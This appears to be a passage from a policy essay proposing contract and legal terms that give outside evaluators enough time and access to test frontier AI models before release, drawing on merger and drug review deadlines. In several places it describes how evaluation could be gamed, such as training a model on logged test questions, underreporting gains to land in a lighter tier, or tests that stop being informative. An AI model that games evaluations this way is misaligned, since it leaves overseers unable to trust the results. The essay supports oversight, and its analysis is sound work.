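The drug goals set a deadline for the reviewer, but don't make a company wait if the reviewer finishes early. American merger law does make companies wait. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers to pay shareholders directly for their shares. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can complete the deal when the wait ends, without needing approval. If the agencies think a deal would harm competition, they have to go to court to stop it.

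The 30 days are therefore both a minimum wait for the companies and a time limit for the agencies, and the agencies can change both. They can end the wait early for a harmless deal, which largely answers the complaint that a fixed minimum delays simple cases for no reason. For a worrying deal, they can send a "second request", which demands far more documents and data. The companies must then wait until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days.

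The FTC (2023) calls the initial deadlines "extraordinarily short", and the system works only because they can be extended. An investigation under a second request can last four to six months or more, according to vLex's *'Re-Animator' Or 'Dead Man Walking'?* (2013). Most deals never receive a second request, so the long wait mainly affects the cases that need it.

Companies sometimes give the agency extra time to avoid a second request. Suppose a buyer files on 1 June, and the agency still has questions on 29 June. The buyer can withdraw the filing that day and refile on 1 July, which starts a new 30-day wait. The reviewers then have until 31 July, twice as long as they had at first.

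The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) lists the conditions for refiling without a new fee. The buyer must withdraw before the first waiting period ends and before any second request arrives, then refile within two business days with updated documents. It can do this only once, and only if the deal hasn't changed materially. A substantially different deal needs a new filing and another fee.

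Companies had used the procedure informally for 30 years before the FTC wrote it into its rules in 2013. The FTC describes it as entirely under the control of the companies that file, but they give the extra month because the agency could otherwise impose a much longer delay. The AI industry prefers this kind of negotiated extension to a fixed minimum, but this one depends on the reviewer having a legal power that METR and Apollo lack.

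### The EU's clock

The European Commission reviews mergers above a certain size, and companies may not complete them until it approves. The EU Merger Regulation gives it 25 working days for a first phase, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, extendable to 125.

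The first phase starts only when the Commission has a complete notification, which gives companies a reason to hand over good information early. Companies usually discuss drafts with Commission officials beforehand, often for months in difficult cases, so the formal 25 days can greatly understate how long officials have had to study a deal.

The Commission can also stop the clock. If the companies fail to provide information it has asked for, it can issue a formal decision demanding it, and the days stop counting until a full answer arrives. If the companies miss a deadline for internal documents on day 20 of the first phase and send them 12 working days later, the Commission still has its last five days, and the phase ends 37 working days after it began. Without this power, the companies could use up nearly half of the review by responding slowly.

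If the Commission makes no decision in time, the regulation treats the merger as cleared. This deemed permission is stronger than the American version, because the American agencies can still sue after their waiting period ends. Clearance by default appears to be very rare. The Commission has enough staff to decide nearly every case on time, and it can move a doubtful merger into the second phase. But a staff shortage would not pause the deadline, so the European record is weak evidence of how the same rule would work for an agency that was chronically behind.

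### Where the comparison fails

A medicine stays the same while the FDA reviews it, though the company may send new data about it. An AI model and its safeguards may still be changing while outsiders test them, so evaluators can lose time on results that no longer apply.

Drug reviewers also start with more evidence than outside evaluators of AI do. Human trials of a drug typically take five to ten years, and the application that follows can run to 100,000 pages, according to Cohen and colleagues. AI evaluators have to produce much of their evidence during the testing window, so losing a month could hurt them more than it would hurt a drug reviewer. But the FDA decides whether a drug goes on sale, and its staff may feel pressure to approve it by a certain date. METR doesn't decide whether a model launches, so it can report that it ran out of time without delaying the launch.

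Merger reviewers can legally require companies to hand over documents, and the deal waits until they do, while most AI evaluators can only request them. The FDA also had many times the staff of any AI evaluator, even after it cut more than one in six of its employees in April 2025. The cut was about 3,500 posts, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review article.

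The lengths of these reviews don't carry over to AI models either. A drug can stay in use for decades, so a year of review is a small part of its life. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had needed a standard drug review, its successor would have been ready about nine months before the review ended.

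## Terms that would secure enough time

Merger reviewers can rely on their deadlines because the law specifies when the review period starts, what stops it and what happens when it expires. A minimum period for AI testing would need the same detail. Without it, a developer could promise 20 business days, give evaluators an early checkpoint over a slow connection, and launch on schedule after very little useful testing.

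### What developers and evaluators have put in writing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarizes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, but specifies no number of days or level of access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise that could be kept without any testing: the developer will arrange outside tests of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them and if good testers are available.

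The agreements with governments are harder to judge. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's latest agreements allow tests before and after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. But neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published the text of an agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether any guarantees a number of days. Private contracts are mostly secret too. Adan and colleagues couldn't see the contract terms, so they had to judge access and independence from outward signs.

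Evaluators have been more specific about their conditions, though not about time. Their AEF-1 standard calls for "sufficient time" and "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, the right to publish, and protection from retaliation. The letter gives no number of days. The terms proposed below build on these documents, but every day count except 20 is a judgement.

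### Starting the clock

Wang lists three possible starting points for a waiting period: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer ends up using. Counting from the first would include days that evaluators spent on a model nobody will use. If the period starts at the final version, every late fix restarts the wait. The best starting point is therefore a near-final checkpoint, which a contract could define as one made after the developer has finished all training meant to raise the model's abilities.

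The evaluator also needs working access. A developer could email login details on a Friday evening and count the review period from then, even if the account lacked the tools the tests need. To prevent this, the period could start only when the evaluator confirms that a short set of trial runs has succeeded. An evaluator might delay confirming to gain time, so the period should start automatically after two business days unless the evaluator has reported a specific fault.

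When several evaluators test a model, each should have its own count of review days, so that a developer couldn't give one friendly evaluator 20 days and the others three. The counts should run at the same time. The developer would have to name all the evaluators before the first count starts, so that nobody could delay the launch by joining late.

### Counting the days

Counting the review period in business days suits the evaluators who do the work. Ten calendar days starting on Thursday 24 December 2026 would include only five American business days. Holidays differ between countries, so the contract has to specify whose calendar applies, and the evaluator's is the fairest choice.

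For example, Apollo received its second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Monday 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. If that Monday counts as the first day, Apollo had eight full business days. Twenty business days would have run to Friday 20 February, or to Monday 23 February if the count left out Presidents' Day, an American holiday when British evaluators would have been at work. Counting from the first checkpoint, which arrived on Saturday 24 January, would have added two calendar days but no business days.

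### Outages and slow connections

If the review period keeps running while the model is unavailable, the evaluator loses testing time because of the developer's faults. The simplest remedy is to add a business day for each one lost. But an outage from Friday to Sunday would extend the period by only one business day, although it stops automated tests for three days. The developer could make up the lost weekend runs by providing extra capacity the following week.

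A developer could also keep the connection open but make it too slow to be useful. A contract can deal with this by counting each day toward the review period in proportion to the capacity the evaluator received. Suppose the developer promised 1,000 test runs a day, but the evaluator can make only 400 a day for five days. Those five days count as two, and the developer owes three more.

That rule does little if the developer promises too little capacity, so the promised amount should be based on the evaluator's test plan. For example, a team that wants to finish 20,000 runs in ten days needs capacity for 2,000 a day, beyond what other testers are using.

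### When the model changes

If every change restarted the review period, a developer that found a flaw on day 18 would lose almost four weeks by fixing it, and might leave the flaw in. But a developer could submit a weak version and launch a stronger one if no change restarted the period.

A workable rule would give evaluators at least five business days with the new version after a safety fix, though those days could overlap with the time left in their original review period. If the new version were substantially more capable, the full period would start again.

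The table applies these rules to Opus 4.6. The interruptions are invented, and all but the first row leave out Presidents' Day.

| What happens | Last day of testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing interrupts the 20 days, and the holiday counts | Friday 20 February |
| Nothing interrupts the 20 days | Monday 23 February |
| Access fails for three days, from 3 to 5 February | Thursday 26 February |
| The developer makes a safety fix on 18 February | Tuesday 24 February |
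| The developer submits a much more capable version on 18 February | Tuesday 17 March |

The safety fix delays the developer by one business day and the more capable version by 16, so developers have a reason to call extra training a safety fix, or to split one large improvement into several small ones. Evaluators can check for both by running a fixed set of tests on the new version and comparing the results with those of the version they started with. If they compared each version only with the one before it, small improvements could add up unnoticed.

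A fingerprint of the weights would reveal an unreported change to them, but the developer has to list new tools, instructions and safeguards separately. The developer should also keep the tested version available after launch because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, other researchers need it to repeat the results.

### Depth of access

An evaluator with only the public version of a model may learn little about its most dangerous abilities in twenty days, because the model will refuse many of the test questions. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off the safeguards, retrain the model, and talk regularly with the staff who know the model best. The institute also asks for a guarantee that the developer won't log its tests, since a developer that had seen the questions could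 train the next model to pass.

Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions and safeguards that can be switched on and off even in their lowest level of access. They think developers could already offer the middle level, which adds retraining on chosen examples.

A contract could list the agreed access in an annex and start the review period only once the evaluator has all of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them partway through or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. If a developer withdraws access for a genuine security reason, the review period should pause until it restores the access or offers something equally useful, unless the evaluator caused the problem by breaking the security rules. The contract should also set a deadline for documents, because a long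 technical file that arrives on day 18 is almost useless.

### Days for the developer's response

The EU code's 20 business days cover testing and analysis, so time for the developer to respond must be added to them. Five more business days would give a developer time to tighten a safeguard or postpone the launch, though probably not to retrain the model. For Opus 4.6, these five days would have run from 24 February to 2 March, allowing a release on 3 March.

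A developer could spend those five days preparing its launch and reply only that it had noted the findings. The contract should therefore require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing. If the evaluator found nothing serious, it could waive the five days.

The power to waive days creates a new risk, because a developer may press the evaluator to use it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 guards poorly against such pressure. The standard's question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic during the autumn 2026 assessment of the company, yet the answer on the form was still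 "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, but the form's question didn't cover them.

Scientific journals ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. An evaluator could adopt a similar rule for anyone who signs a waiver and exclude people discussing a job with the developer.

### Unfinished tests and serious findings

Delays caused by the developer already pause the review period, but the evaluator may still run out of time. It could then take one extension of ten business days. After that, the developer could launch, but would have to list the unfinished tests in the system card and keep the evaluator's access open until they were done. These terms would be too lenient for a model that might cause a catastrophe, so in that case a regulator should have to decide whether the launch can go ahead.

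The evaluator should also be able to claim ten extra days for a serious finding. Three kinds of finding would justify it:

- The model appears to cross a danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy.
- It behaves in a harmful way that the evaluator can't yet explain.
- The existing tests have stopped being informative, as Apollo's did with Opus 4.6.

Ten more business days would have given Apollo until 9 March. That might not have been enough, since investigating a model's alignment can take months, but Apollo could at least have started new experiments.

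Either party could abuse this term. The developer might deny that a finding was serious, and a cautious evaluator might claim extra days for every model. The contract could name an independent expert to settle such disputes within three business days and allow a further extension only if there is new evidence.

### Emergencies

A developer may have a good reason to release a model early, for example if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the current model and the new one fixes it. Wang's emergency rule for internal use covers one named checkpoint and one incident. A rule for public release could also restrict the model to the users who need it and end the permission after ten business days unless the evaluators had finished by then.

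The definition of an emergency matters most, because a developer under pressure may see a rival's launch as one. The contract could limit emergencies to cases where harm is already happening, the new model would reduce it, and the developer can't stop it by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the old model. A developer shouldn't need an exception to strengthen the safeguards on a model that is already public.

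### The right to publish

Evaluators should always be free to publish how many days they had, which version they tested, what access the developer refused, and whether they finished. Once a model is public, competitors could learn almost nothing useful from these facts.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a model for this. It gives the exact assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. METR also states that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers who can't see the confidential material at least know whether the conclusions depended on it.

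The findings may need some redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow a developer to remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. A limit of ten business days would be reasonable. If the developer hadn't replied by then, the evaluator could publish, so the developer would gain nothing by delaying.

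A developer can also punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove this threat. The signatories of the forum's letter want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report. A contract could also cover a developer's next three major models instead of one, so that a single critical report wouldn't end the evaluator's access. The evaluator would face the same pressure again near the end of the contract, unless a regulator chose the evaluators.

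### One period or several

A single period is simple, and a developer has no way to argue for a shorter one. Its drawback is that evaluators spend as long on a small update as on a model that can do something new. Three tiers would divide their time better:

| Tier | Time for testing | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 5 to 10 business days | Known tests show no material gain, and the model has no powerful new tools |
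| Substantially new model | About 20 business days | The model is clearly more capable but probably below the next danger threshold |
| Large jump in ability | At least 40 business days, then until evaluators have answered the agreed questions | The model may cross a danger threshold, or existing tests are too easy to measure it |

The five-day figure applies to an evaluator that has already connected its software and tested the previous model. An evaluator that has done neither would need the full ten days.

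Suppose a developer releases eight minor updates, three substantially new models and one large jump in a year. If each release got 20 business days of review, one evaluation team would need 240 days, about a full working year. If minor updates got five days, substantially new models 20 and the large jump 60, the team would need 40 + 60 + 60 = 160 days. That is a third less work, with three times as long spent on the most dangerous model.

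This saving depends on putting each model in the right tier. The developer knows the model best, so it should propose the tier and supply the evidence. But because the developer has a financial reason to choose a low tier, the evaluator could object within three business days. The higher tier would then apply until a regulator, or an expert named in the contract, decides.

Developers could try to game the tiers by calling a model "5.1" instead of "6" to make it sound like a minor update, so the tier should depend on test results, not on the name. Developers could also split a major update into a series of small ones, so evaluators should compare each model with the last one that had a full review, much as Wang's rule does for internal use.

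A developer might also test its own model half-heartedly and report a small gain. Under its framework, OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The same caution could apply to tiers, with a model placed in the top tier unless the evidence rules out a large gain.

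Another part of the framework would be a poor precedent for a rule on outside testing. OpenAI regularly considers whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. With that exception in the rule, a developer that launches models frequently could use it repeatedly.

A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer adds web search or other tools, lets the model handle longer inputs, or allows customers to retrain it. Such changes should be able to move a model into a higher tier.

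Testing may also show that a model was placed in the wrong tier. If a ten-day check reveals unexpected hacking skill on day six, the model should move to the 20-day tier, with 14 days left. A top-tier review could go on forever, so every 20 business days the evaluator should have to list the remaining questions and explain how it will answer them. If it has no credible plan, the regulator should decide whether to allow the launch based on the evidence available.

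### Contract, public commitment, purchasing condition or law

The same terms could go into four kinds of document, which differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Who can enforce it | How a developer could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | One developer | The evaluator | Choose another evaluator next time |
| Public commitment | The developer that makes it | Mostly the press, customers and staff, through publicity | Rewrite it before an awkward launch |
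| Purchasing condition | Developers that want a particular customer | The customer | Release the model to everyone else first |
| Law | Every developer above a set size | A regulator and the courts | Stay below the size limit or dispute the definitions |

Contracts can take effect soonest and contain the most detail, such as how many runs an evaluator gets per day. But an evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill is unlikely to sue. Paying the evaluator for breaches would give it a financial reason to find them, which would damage its independence, so any payment should go to someone else, such as a fund for AI safety research. The most practical remedy may be to give the evaluator the right to announce a breach immediately.

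A public commitment lets outsiders check whether a developer did what it promised, but the developer can change the commitment. OpenAI publishes material changes to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Under a similar rule, a developer could shorten its testing period on 1 March, launch a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. It could prevent this by promising that a shorter period will apply only to models launched at least 90 days after it announces the change.

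A government, bank or hospital group could refuse to buy any model that hadn't had 20 business days of outside testing. It could add this condition when it next renewed a contract, without waiting for a new law. The condition would have to cover each new version, because many AI services automatically move customers to the latest model. The condition wouldn't protect anyone from a model that other people were already using, and a buyer eager for the newest model might drop the condition.

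Only a law can bind developers that would prefer no outside testing. California's SB 53 falls well short of requiring it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Under this approach, a state could require each developer to publish a minimum testing period and report how many days evaluators received. Developers would still choose the minimum, but the public could compare those numbers, and a developer that promised five days would have to defend that choice publicly.

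A stricter law needs a penalty larger than the profit from breaking it. Suppose a law had required 20 business days of testing for Opus 4.6, ending on 23 February. A launch on 5 February would have been 19 days early. If each day of delay costs a developer $20 million, the illustrative figure used earlier, launching early would have saved it $380 million. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum for some violations of the FRONTIER Act, would come to $19 million. If the regulator caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $760 million to make early launches unprofitable.

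Fines of that size are politically difficult, and courts may reduce them. A regulator could instead order the developer to withdraw the model until evaluators have had the rest of the review period. That would remove most of the gain from launching early and let the evaluators finish their tests. Open-weight models can't be recalled, so for those the regulator could only fine the developer.
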